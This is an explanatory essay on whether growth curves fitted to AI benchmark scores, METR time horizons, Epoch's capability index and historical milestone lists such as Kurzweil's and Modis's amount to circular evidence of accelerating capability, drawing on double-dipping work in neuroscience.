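# Circularity in fitting growth curves to milestones, benchmarks and hardware as evidence of AI capability growth

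## What a growth curve shows, and when the argument from it is circular

Many claims about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is improving rest on a growth curve, a function of time fitted to data points and taken to show how fast something grows. The points can be historical milestones, the speed and price of computer chips, scores on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), or the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. People conclude from such curves that AI capability doubles every so many months, has recently started growing faster, or will reach some level by some date. Critics often answer that these conclusions are circular because the curve only reflects how its makers chose the points, the tests or the axis.

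It matters who is right. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how a single chart of this sort convinced many people that AI as a whole advances exponentially. The chart also helped start a campaign to slow AI development, with supporters such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

That chart comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. It plots each system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which the system succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. On a linear scale in minutes, the curve is almost flat for years and then rises steeply. The research group Epoch AI publishes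 a very different-looking chart of much the same systems. Epoch combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best systems' ECI scores have risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models (systems that work through a problem at length before answering) came out in September 2024.

Three systems are enough to show the conflict.

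| AI system | Release | Time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 126.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 293 minutes | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 719 minutes | 155.0 |

Opus 4.5 came 32 months after GPT-4, and Opus 4.6 came about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. The second gain is about a fifth of the first in ECI points, but one and a half times as large in minutes of time horizon. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the two charts are "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis", and the table supports this. The horizon doubled 6.2 times from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 and 1.3 times from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, so the second gain is again about a fifth of the first when counted in doublings. A match this close is partly luck, since the longest horizons have wide error bars. The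 two sides can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the last version step was small or the largest in history.

Newer data have not settled the argument. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's work in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a press account of the update, which says that some capabilities still grow exponentially with far longer tasks in the suite, but that the systems do worse at work that requires judgement.

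### Growth laws, log axes and R-squared

In a made-up example, a quantity is 10 in year 0, then 12, 15, 20 and 30 in the next four years.

Linear growth, y = a + bt, adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth, y = a·e^(rt), multiplies by the same factor every year, so its doubling time is constant at ln 2 / r, or about 0.69/r. In hyperbolic growth, which in its simplest form is y = b/(T − t), each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the quantity grows without bound as t approaches the date T. A sigmoid, y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))), is an S-shaped curve that is nearly exponential at first, is steepest at time m, and then levels off towards a ceiling K.

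The made-up series is hyperbolic. It comes from the formula 60/(6 − t), so its doubling time shrinks: going from 10 to 20 takes three years, from 15 to 30 takes two, and from 30 to 60 will take one.

Now suppose an analyst sees only the five values and suspects exponential growth. The usual move is to plot them on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so that 10 lies as far from 20 as 20 does from 40. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives log y = log a + rt, which is a straight line, and people judge straightness by eye much better than they judge curvature. The standard numerical check is R-squared:

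R² = 1 − (sum of the curve's squared misses) / (sum of the squared misses of a flat line at the average)

An R-squared of 1 means that the curve passes through every point, and 0 means that it does no better than the flat line. For the five values, the best straight line on the log axis has an R-squared of 0.974 and corresponds to growth of 31% a year, or a doubling time of 2.6 years. Comparison with other curves shows that this R-squared is not strong support for exponential growth, though most readers would take it as such.

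| Curve | R² on the log axis | Forecast for year 5 | Forecast for year 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, fitted on an ordinary axis | 0.86 | 32 | 75 |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 300 | 0.97 | 36 | 193 |
| Exponential | 0.97 | 36 | 415 |
| Hyperbola | 1.00 | 60 | none (infinite at year 6) |

The exponential and the sigmoid fit equally well to two decimal places, but ten years after the last data point they differ by a factor of two. The hyperbola fits best only because the made-up series contains no noise. The exponential is never off by more than 8%, so measurement errors of that size, which are modest for AI evaluation, could hide the hyperbola's advantage.

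R-squared measures how much better a curve fits the data than a flat line does, and for nearly any series that rises year after year, a fitted curve will do much better. A high R-squared on a log axis therefore supports only the claim that the series rose in a fairly orderly way. To favour one growth law, an analyst has to compare its fit with those of other growth laws.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or a hyperbolic curve did. METR decided against a sigmoid because it had seen no sign of slowing, and because the left side of a sigmoid looks exponential, so small changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. On three of the measures,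 several faster-than-linear curves fitted well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. Epoch takes the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting, so an "exponential" in its list is a double exponential in minutes, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the inference from a chart to a claim about AI looks like this:

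1. These points follow this curve.
2. Nobody chose the points so as to make them follow it.
3. The plotted quantity tracks capability in equal units, so that one more unit is the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale.
4. The curve will continue.

The conclusion is that capability grows, and will go on growing, at the stated rate.

People who quote such charts usually defend premise 1 and leave the other premises unstated. The conflict between the two charts concerns premise 3. Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so a ten-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. If minutes of time horizon are read the same way, Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 by more than Opus 4.5 improved on a model with a horizon of zero, because 719 minus 293 is 426, which is more than 293. These readings can't both be right about the same capability, because ECI behaves roughly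 like the logarithm of time horizon. Lewis thinks neither is right. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs, so the strong reading comes more from the chart's audience than from METR.

Even a perfect fit cannot establish premise 4. The made-up series fits its hyperbola perfectly, but no real quantity could follow that curve past year 6. Extending a curve requires a separate reason to expect that whatever drives it will persist. If that reason fails, the forecast is wrong, but the argument is not circular.

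An argument is circular when its premises already contain or guarantee its conclusion. With growth curves, the guarantee is usually hidden in the procedure that produced the chart. A fit is circular if the choice of data or scale would have produced the reported trend regardless of how AI capabilities had actually changed.

### Circular by construction, by selection and by calibration

A fit is circular by construction when any data would have given the same curve. Replacing each value in the made-up series with its rank, counting up from the lowest, gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is a perfect straight line with an R-squared of 1. The values 10, 11, 500, 501 and 9,000 would give the same line. Premise 1 is then trivially true and provides no information about the quantity. Lewis gives an AI example in which one company holds a much stronger model in reserve while every other company stops work.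 Releasing the model in one go raises the top rank by one, but releasing a hundred small upgrades on the way to it raises the top rank by a hundred. The chart then shows an unprecedented burst of progress towards the same model, because the ranks only count releases.

Circularity by selection, where someone picks the items with the trend in mind, undermines premise 2. Suppose each of the five years offers a few dozen candidate achievements, with sizes scattered between 5 and 60 and no trend. A chart-maker who expects a doubling every two years can pick the candidates closest to 10, 14, 20, 28 and 40 in successive years and get an exponential curve. Another who expects stagnation can pick one candidate near 12 from each year. Every number on both charts is accurate. This doesn't require bad faith, since a person who believes that progress comes in ever quicker steps may do the same thing without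 noticing when listing the important steps.

A fit can be circular in a third way, by calibration, when someone defines the unit so that the trend holds. For example, if we convert each value y in the made-up series to u = 6 − 60/y, the series becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and progress is exactly one unit a year. This result isn't evidence that progress was steady, because it comes from the choice of formula. Classical IQ tests are a real case. As Lewis explains, their makers convert people's ranks into positions on a bell curve, so IQ follows a bell curve by definition, which doesn't show whether intelligence does too.

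A steady trend on a calibrated scale can still break when new data arrive. The formula for u was fitted to five values, and the sixth may not follow the trend. If the quantity reaches 40 in year 5 instead of 60, u is 4.5 and the steady trend ends. A calibrated scale can therefore gain some support from data that arrive after it is fixed, whereas a chart of ranks never can, because its trend is steady by construction.

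### Double dipping in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have studied how selection affects evidence more thoroughly than AI researchers have, after finding that selection errors were widespread in their own journals. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity in about 100,000 small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers can't discuss every voxel, so they select the interesting ones and analyse those. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues gave the name "double dipping" to using the same data for both selection and analysis.

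Their main demonstration used brain recordings from people looking at pictures of objects. In one task the viewers judged whether the object was animate, and in another whether it was pleasant. The researchers wanted to know whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region that responds to objects, carried information about the kind of object and about the task. They first used all the recordings to select the voxels that responded differently between at least one pair of conditions. They then split the data, training a simple pattern classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered runs. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

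Then they ran the same analysis on random numbers. The accuracy was just as high.

The researchers divided the data into training and test sets only after using both to select voxels, so the division did not prevent circularity. Among thousands of voxels, some will by chance respond the same way in the odd and even runs, and the selection step had kept those. When the researchers repeated the work and selected voxels with separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, they could no longer identify the task. Their accuracy in identifying the kind of object fell to about 75%, which was still statistically significant.

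So the circular analysis had made a real effect and an imaginary one look alike, and only a new analysis with independent selection could separate them. Rejecting both results because of the circularity would have been a mistake, as would keeping both. Critics of AI growth curves sometimes reject a result once they find circularity, without checking whether the effect is real.

A second demonstration, a simulation, shows that selecting data with a strict statistical test does not prevent bias in a later comparison if the selection favours one side of it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. A strict test for voxels that responded more to A than to D found the region, but at its edges the test favoured voxels in which noise had raised the response to A. When they then compared A with B in the selected voxels,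 where the true difference was zero, they found a significant difference in 20 of 100 simulations, whereas a valid test at that threshold should find one in about 5 of 100.

They also read all 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57 of them (42%). They did not say that the papers' main claims were wrong, since some distortions would be slight and some would affect only side results. They argued that the practice persists because circularity is "the error that beautifies results", so authors and editors have little reason to look for it. That explanation also applies to other fields.

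Selecting milestones or benchmarks that show a smooth upward trend, and then measuring the trend in that selection, is double dipping, just like selecting voxels that show a difference between conditions and then measuring the difference in those voxels. The analysis can be circular even if the items weren't selected for their trend. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers, gives an example in which researchers group neurons by their activity before a treatment and then find that activity rose in the low group. Part of that rise is automatic, because some neurons were in the low group only through a chance low reading, and a second reading tends to be nearer the average.

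### Faults that resemble circularity

Overfitting is the problem most similar to circularity by construction. A polynomial with five adjustable coefficients passes exactly through any five points, so it scores an R-squared of 1 on the made-up series and would score 1 on any other. But it predicts 50 for year 5, where the true value is 60, because it fits the noise as well as the signal. Overfitting alone is only a bad fit, but it becomes circular by construction when somebody cites the perfect score as evidence that growth really follows the polynomial. Testing on fresh data reveals both overfitting and double dipping. It doesn't help with a chart of ranks, because the fresh data would also be ranks.

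Cherry-picking ordinarily means showing the favourable results and leaving out the others. Epoch AI tested four measures for a recent acceleration and found it in three. The fourth, built from a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed none. Epoch reported all four. An advocate who quoted only the other three would mislead the audience about AI in general, but each of those three trends would still be a finding that could have gone the other way. Kriegeskorte and colleagues likewise distinguished selective reporting of accurate results from selection that distorts the results themselves. Picking whole charts for their slope after the fact is selective reporting, whereas picking the points inside a chart for how well they fit the line distorts the result.

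Another objection concerns construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons estimated from METR's chart with figures from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the chart-based estimates are 33 times the horizon that OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times the one that Google found. Naam adds that the gap is widening. If he is right, anyone who reads METR's trend as a trend in real research work is badly mistaken, and premise 3 fails. But this objection is not about circularity. A bathroom scale that people mistake for a measure of fitness still measures weight accurately, and its readings change with what they eat.

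### Choices, and the test for circularity

Defenders of growth curves have a good general reply to the charge of circularity, which is that all measurement involves choices. Somebody has to decide which tasks go into a test suite, whom to time on them and which success rate counts. If depending on choices made a result circular, every result would be circular. Kriegeskorte and colleagues, who are strict about circularity, also accept that a researcher's assumptions should decide which bars appear in a bar chart, but say that they must not decide how tall the bars are.

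In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human working times that underlie METR's chart and found that this affected the time horizons much more than their doubling time. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two human testers would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for the testers' failed attempts raises them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

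If all five values in the made-up series are multiplied by 2.3, they become 23, 27.6, 34.5, 46 and 69. On a log axis, this shifts the whole series up by a constant distance but leaves its slope unchanged, so the doubling time is still 2.6 years. An error changes the slope only if it grows or shrinks along the series. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error that the published data cannot rule out. If METR tended to put stronger people on the harder tasks, the times recorded for long tasks would be too short, and the true doubling time would differ from the estimate. So the reply from choices is right in general, but someone still has to work out which feature of the result each choice affects.

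That suggests testing whether the same procedure could have given a different answer. To do this, we keep the procedure fixed, including the rule for choosing points, the scale and the type of curve, and ask what the chart would have looked like if AI systems had improved at half the speed, irregularly, or not at all. If it would have looked the same, it is no evidence about AI. When reasoning can't settle the question, simulation can, as it did with random numbers for the brain recordings.

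Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, defines circular analysis as giving a model a test that it will almost always pass, and then accepting the model because it passed. He connects this with Mayo's account of severe testing, in which a claim gains no support from a check that it was bound to survive ("bad evidence, no test"). Rubinov mostly discusses a version that new data do not fix, in which researchers compare a new idea only with a rival too weak to win. An analyst who supports exponential growth with R-squared alone is doing something similar, because R-squared compares the fitted curve only with a flat line.

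Applied to METR's chart, the test shows fairly clearly that the exponential is not produced by the S-shaped curve METR fits to each system's successes and failures, although critics have proposed that it is. That curve gives one horizon for one system, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that the release dates "are used nowhere in the model". They call the observed growth "entirely empirical". If the same systems had come out at twice the intervals, the doubling time would have been twice as long, and if they had come out in reverse order, the chart would slope downward.

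An argument from a chart can be circular for one feature of the chart but not another. Epoch and METR have often plotted only systems that beat every earlier one when they came out. A list of record-holders can only go up, so it is circular to cite the chart's upward direction as proof that AI is improving. Citing the slope is not circular in this way, because the rule for picking record-holders doesn't determine how steeply the records rise.

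Epoch AI finds that its index rises 6 points a year for systems without reasoning and 14 for those with it, so the procedure does not produce the same line every time. But Lewis observes that many new benchmarks arrived at about the same time, many of them aimed at the multi-step problems that reasoning models are good at. Part of the change in slope may therefore come from the new tests. The trend counts as evidence about AI systems only if its slope varies with what the systems can do, rather than with what people decided to test.

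## Lists of historical milestones and the curves drawn through them

Writers on the future were drawing curves through historical milestones well before AI benchmark scores existed. Such a curve needs only a list of events and their dates, so its shape depends heavily on who wrote the list. The best-known example is the "Countdown to Singularity" chart in *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, and the chart is part of his opening argument that this period is coming.

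Each point on Kurzweil's chart is an event, such as the origin of life, the first primates, agriculture, printing or the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. Kurzweil puts two billion years between the origin of life and the next event, the first complex cells, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points in between lie close to a straight line.

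He infers that biological evolution and human technology form one continuous process that has been speeding up since life began. He adds that the line does not depend on his choice of events, because other people's lists show the same trend.

### How the spacing of a list produces the line

Suppose a compiler includes about the same number of events for each factor of ten in age, with as many between 1,000 and 10,000 years ago as between 10,000 and 100,000. If the events are evenly placed within each stretch, each age is the previous one divided by a fixed number r. An event that is a years old has a successor that is a/r years old, so the gap between them is

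g = a − a/r = a × (1 − 1/r)

and taking logarithms gives

log g = log a + log(1 − 1/r).

The last term is the same for every event, so the points lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. This derivation uses no information about evolution or technology. The number of events also makes little difference. With one event per factor of ten, the gap is 90% of the age, and with five it is 37%. That change lowers the line by less than half the height of one factor of ten, on a chart that spans nine or ten of them.

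The table compares a list of this kind with one whose events are evenly spread over ordinary time. All figures are in years.

| Event | Age, even per factor of ten | Gap to next | Age, even over ordinary time | Gap to next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 600,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 900 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
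| 5 | 100 | 90 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

On Kurzweil's axes, the left-hand list gives a line of slope 1 and the right-hand list gives a flat line. Unlike a chart of ranks, this chart can give different lines for different lists, so it is not circular by construction. It can still be circular by selection, because the compiler's spacing of the events determines the line.

In practice, someone compiling a list of milestones has little freedom in how to space them. A list that includes both the origin of life and the Web can't be evenly spaced, because events fourteen years apart would need nearly 300 million entries to cover four billion years. The gap after an event also can't exceed the event's age, because the next event on the list must already have happened. On a plot of gap against age, every point therefore lies below the line where the two are equal. An event from a century ago can't have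 a gap of more than a century, however slowly the world is changing. A list of twenty events that covers four billion years must leave at least one gap of about 200 million years or more at its old end.

Even random dates come close to the line. If someone compiling a list starts ten billion years ago and picks each next event at random from the time that remains before today, the list comes within ten years of the present after about 21 events. Nine in ten points lie less than a factor of ten below the diagonal, and a straight line fitted to them typically has an R-squared of about 0.97.

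The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) set out the slope-1 derivation soon after Kurzweil's book appeared, and suggested that compilers space events this way because people lose interest in events as they recede. Someone writing in 1600 would have found as many momentous events in the previous hundred years as a modern writer finds in the twentieth century. The modern writer reduces those earlier hundred years to the Reformation, but lists radio, television, powered flight and the transistor separately. The post also described a real cause of acceleration, that a larger population makes more breakthroughs, but left open how much of the pattern each explanation accounts for.

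### Extending the line to last month

The newest event on a list has no next event, and so no gap to plot, which is why the points on Kurzweil's chart stop about thirty years before his book. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart. Drum agreed with most of Kurzweil's thesis and was puzzled that the Singularity had not already come. But on a line of slope 1, the gap is a fixed fraction of the event's age, so the line must give a gap of days or weeks for any event a month old.

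The writer Kevin Kelly, in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, turned this into a general objection. A chart of this type points to a singularity at whatever date someone draws it. Kelly argues that a chart drawn in 1800 would have put the singularity in 1800. The algebra supports him. If the gap between milestones is proportional to their age, the number of milestones per year is proportional to 1/age, a hyperbola that becomes infinite on the day from which the compiler counts the ages.

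Kelly also notes that ordinary exponential growth looks almost vertical at whatever date the graph ends. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) illustrates this with four graphs of the same exponential, in which the "knee", where the curve seems to take off, moves from time 70 to time 7 as the vertical scale changes. Kurzweil can accept this because his forecast does not need a special point on the curve. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006), he answers that smooth growth can still have abrupt effects. When the early internet grew from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared, but the same doubling at ten million nodes affected far more people.

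Kurzweil calls Drum's extension "utterly invalid". An axis that gives the logarithm of years before the present cannot show future dates. A trend can be extended only on a chart with a linear time axis, and only after checking that the technology will not run into a limit. He writes that the log-log charts were meant only to show that there has been acceleration.

He is right about forecasts, but Drum extended the line only through the past, from thirty years ago to one month ago, and the axis has plenty of room for that. If the line described how often milestones happen, it should have held over those thirty years. It failed because no one compiling a list is willing to name a new milestone every week. The reply also keeps the claim that the chart demonstrates past acceleration, and the slope-1 derivation undermines that claim.

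The reply does separate the chart from Kurzweil's prediction of a Singularity in the mid-2040s. As AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* explains, that date depends on how much computing capacity the world will produce each year, and therefore on hardware trends over calendar time. Kurzweil also has a chart, with a linear time axis, of how long technologies such as the telephone and television took to reach mass use. Readers can still question his choice of technologies. A contributor to *review of kurzweil the singularity is near* suspects cherry-picking, and a commenter fairly objects that the charge is of little use without specific cases.

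Kurzweil's milestone chart does not support his claim that the rate of "paradigm shifts" doubles every decade. About a century passed between the telephone and the personal computer, and ten doublings would have made the gaps between milestones about a thousand times shorter. On his chart, the gaps shrank from several decades to fourteen years.

### Fifteen lists that share a source

Kurzweil overlays fifteen lists of key events to show that the line does not come from his own choices. The lists' sources include the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History, the astronomer Carl Sagan and the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. The combined points form a thicker band than a single list's, but with the same slope. Fifteen lists would be good evidence if their compilers had worked independently and shared no habits.

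Theodore Modis, the physicist and forecaster who had collected the lists, objected to this use of them. He explains that all the data came from two of his own articles. Boyer had sent him events without dates, so Modis supplied the dates. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses. Both were "heavily biased" by the twelve lists he already had. One source was a class assignment that a biology professor had put online. Kurzweil had counted the fifteenth list as a further source, but it was the average of thirteen of the others. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period from the Big Bang to the present with dates of its own.

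The original article, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002), prints every list, so readers can check them against the derivation. Modis's own list has 25 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet. Each factor of ten between 100 and ten billion years ago contains two to four of them, which is close to the spacing the derivation assumes. On Kurzweil's axes, the best straight line through the list has a slope of 0.99 and an R-squared of 0.995.

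Sagan's list compresses the history of the universe into one calendar year, in which a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. Fifteen successive entries, from the first worms to the first hominids, are 38 to 50 million years apart, or about one a day. Eleven entries, from the first dynasties of Sumer and Egypt to the present, are 400 to 500 years apart, or about one a second. There is no acceleration within either stretch. It appears when Sagan changes to a smaller unit of the calendar. Modis noticed this too, and wrote that Sagan seemed "driven by the structure of the time buckets".

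The list by the physicists John Barrow and Joseph Silk even slows down for a time. The gaps between its milestones grow from 100 million years to a billion between the collapse of the cloud that formed the solar system and the appearance of life large enough to see. Some individual lists therefore lack the "smooth acceleration" that Kurzweil sees across the lists. That acceleration is a feature of the whole band of points, and the limits at both ends would produce it anyway.

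Several of the lists also follow their compilers' own ancestry, from mammals to apes, the human family, the genus *Homo* and modern humans. Each group is part of the one before it, so it originated later. A similar list for horses would also run from mammals to ever narrower and younger groups, but nobody would take it as evidence that the history of the universe was speeding up towards the appearance of horses.

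### Two curves through the same milestones

Modis pooled the 302 dates from thirteen of the lists and sorted them into time buckets that widen logarithmically into the past. He set the widths so that each bucket caught one cluster of dates, and the clusters became 28 "canonical milestones". Modis says this was not arbitrary, because he could see the clusters in the data. But taking one milestone from each logarithmic bucket will tend to produce milestones that are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

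To measure growth, he next defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all milestones were equally important. The complexity a milestone adds is then a constant divided by the gap that follows it. The calculation uses no facts about organisms or machines. His result that complexity has grown ever faster therefore means only that the gaps have shrunk, so it is circular by calibration.

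Modis fitted an exponential and a logistic (sigmoid) curve to these figures. He plotted complexity against milestone number because every curve was impossibly steep when plotted against time. In the exponential fit, each milestone adds 2.13 times as much complexity as the one before, so each gap is 2.13 times shorter. This ratio is the r of the slope-1 derivation, and it depends on how finely the compiler divides history. With twice as many milestones per factor of ten, it would fall to about 1.46.

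The two curves make very different forecasts.

| Milestone after the internet | Gap before it, exponential | Gap before it, logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 13.4 years | 38 years |
| 2nd | 6.3 years | 45 years |
| 3rd | 3.0 years | 69 years |
| 10th | about 5 days | 10,800 years |

Modis preferred the logistic curve, which fitted somewhat better. If the milestones really followed a logistic curve, chance alone would produce misfits at least as large as those observed about 70% of the time. The equivalent figure for the exponential was 30%, so neither curve can be ruled out. He also thought it absurd that, under the exponential, all future milestones would fall within the next 26 years. But the logistic curve has odd consequences too. Modis concluded from it that the universe has about another 15 billion years to go, because the formula he chose is symmetrical and its midpoint falls around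 1990.

Later events have partly tested the two forecasts. In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis notes that the exponential predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. He expected the next one around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and other fields. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts AI as a milestone that has already arrived, comparable in importance to the internet, and expects the next around 2050 to 2052.

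The steep exponential has probably failed, since it predicted that milestones would be only days apart by now. The logistic forecast is harder to judge because the person who made it also decides what counts as a milestone. An enthusiast for acceleration could nominate the smartphone for 2008 and the large language model for 2018, and the method has no rule for deciding whether they belong on the list. A fair test needs milestones that someone specified before they happened.

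### Huebner's count of innovations per person

A much longer list gave nearly the opposite result. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, used a reference book by the science writers Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans that lists 8,583 important events in science and technology. He took the 7,198 events since the Dark Ages and divided the number in each year by world population. The curve he fitted to the results peaks in 1873, then falls to the highest level of the Dark Ages by 2024.

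He checked this against US patents per resident, which peaked in 1916. Reason (2005) reported that the rate had halved by 1985 and recovered to three-quarters of its peak by 1999. Patent counts don't rely on a historian's judgement, but they do depend on patent laws, and the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* points out that these changed a good deal over the period. The same article cites Woodley (2012), who found that Huebner's index correlates at 0.865 with one based on Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. So the result doesn't come from one reference book alone, although two historians of technology can overlook the same things.

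The peak depends heavily on dividing by population. Huebner acknowledges that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth. Multiplying his fitted curve by world population gives a little over 20 listed events a year in 1873 and about 36 in 2000. Whether innovation is speeding up or slowing down therefore depends on whether it is measured in total or per person. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, adds that the people who produce innovations are a shrinking share of the world's population. If so, the rate per person can fall even while innovators are as productive as ever. Huebner replies to such doubts that other denominators, such as world output per person, would make the decline steeper. They would, but that doesn't show that any of them is the right one.

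He also claims that humanity has reached about 85% of the economic limit of technology. He got this figure by fitting a modified bell curve and comparing the area under it so far with the total area. A bell curve always has a finite total area, so the existence of a limit follows from his choice of curve. The decline does come from the data, which could have shown a rise instead.

*Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005) reports that Kurzweil responded that Huebner had used an arbitrary list of events with "no basis as a measure of innovation". This criticism is reasonable, but it applies at least as well to the Countdown chart, which has a few dozen events compared with Huebner's thousands.

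John Smart of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, who also expects a singularity, accepted Huebner's data but explained them differently. He told Adler that innovation has moved "under the hood", into computation that people no longer notice. Designing and building a modern car takes an enormous amount of computation, none of which appears in a history of inventions. Smart's review, *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), adds that innovation by humans may naturally level off as rising incomes and better technology satisfy people's needs. Huebner answered that an innovation is probably minor if the chroniclers of technology don't notice it.

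Smart may well be right about the car. But if a rising count of milestones is evidence of acceleration, and a falling count means that the acceleration has become hidden, then no count could be evidence against acceleration. Anyone who adopts Smart's explanation therefore has to give up milestone lists, including Kurzweil's, as evidence. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, proposed to Adler that people instead track particular capabilities, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. He said that some of these have grown exponentially and some have not.

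### A singular date in the late 2020s

The most precise claims about milestones come from the Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev. In Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, he took Modis's canonical milestones and replaced each gap with its inverse, which gives a rate in milestones per year. He then searched for the hyperbola that fits best, and found

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

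where t is the calendar year. The R-squared is 0.999. A separate list by the physicist Alexander Panov, who worked in Moscow from different sources, gives a singular date of 2027. World population also followed a hyperbola until the 1970s, and the singular date of that curve is 2027 as well. Korotayev (2022) sets the equations for milestones and population side by side, with exponents of 1.01 and 0.99.

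Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential, but Korotayev points out that a straight line of slope 1 on log-log axes is a hyperbola. Korotayev thinks 2029 more likely marks a turning point, after which development will gradually slow down, and he does not expect anything explosive that year.

He takes the close fit as evidence of strict regularities in the evolution of complexity over billions of years. The slope-1 derivation explains most of it more simply, since milestones spaced evenly per factor of ten give an exponent of 1 whatever happened in history. The constant in the formula must be greater than 1, because the gap after a milestone can't exceed that milestone's age. A value of 2.054 means each milestone is about half as old as the one before.

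The date of the singularity remains to be explained, and nearly all the information about it comes from the last few milestones, even though the data span billions of years. Moving the date from 2029 back to 1999 changes the predicted rate of milestones 10,000 years ago by about 0.3%, too little to detect in any list. But it cuts the predicted gap between milestones around 1950 from 38 years to 24. Modis's list has a 45-year gap there, between the cluster around DNA and the transistor and the one around the internet, which favours a later date.

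Other analysts have reached different dates. *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (Korotayev, 2017) gives 2004, in its slides, for a singularity named after Panov and the historian Igor Diakonov. Panov did his analysis in 2003, so the date was very close to his own present, as Kelly's argument would predict. Richard Coren, whose list is one of Kurzweil's fifteen, dated printing and digital electronics by counting years back from 2140.

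The population curve is better evidence than any of the lists because it doesn't depend on judgments about what is important enough to count. It gives some reason to believe that human history really did speed up. It provides no evidence about the pace of evolution before humans, and its agreement with the milestone dates to within two years means little because those dates are so loosely determined. Huebner's data suggest a much gentler acceleration. Between 1873 and 2000, the rate in Korotayev's formula rises more than fivefold, while the yearly number of events implied by Huebner's curve less than doubles.

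### What a list from 1900 could settle

All these compilers worked within a few decades of one another, so their lists can't show whether milestones crowd towards the present because history accelerated or because compilers favour recent events. Lists from another period could show this. One written in 1900 would be especially useful, because real acceleration and recency bias would lead to different lists.

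Korotayev's formula implies that the number of milestones between two years is 2.054 times the natural logarithm of (2029 − first year)/(2029 − last year). For the twentieth century this gives 3.1, and Modis's list has three (modern physics, the cluster around DNA and the transistor, and the internet). For the nineteenth century it gives 1.2. If the acceleration is real, a compiler in 1900 applying the same standard should have named about one milestone from the previous hundred years. If compilers simply name three milestones from their own century, the 1900 list should have about three, and the whole curve moves back by a century.

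| | Real acceleration | Recency bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nineteenth-century milestones on a list from 1900 | about 1 | about 3 |
| Singular date fitted to that list | about 2029 | about 1929 |

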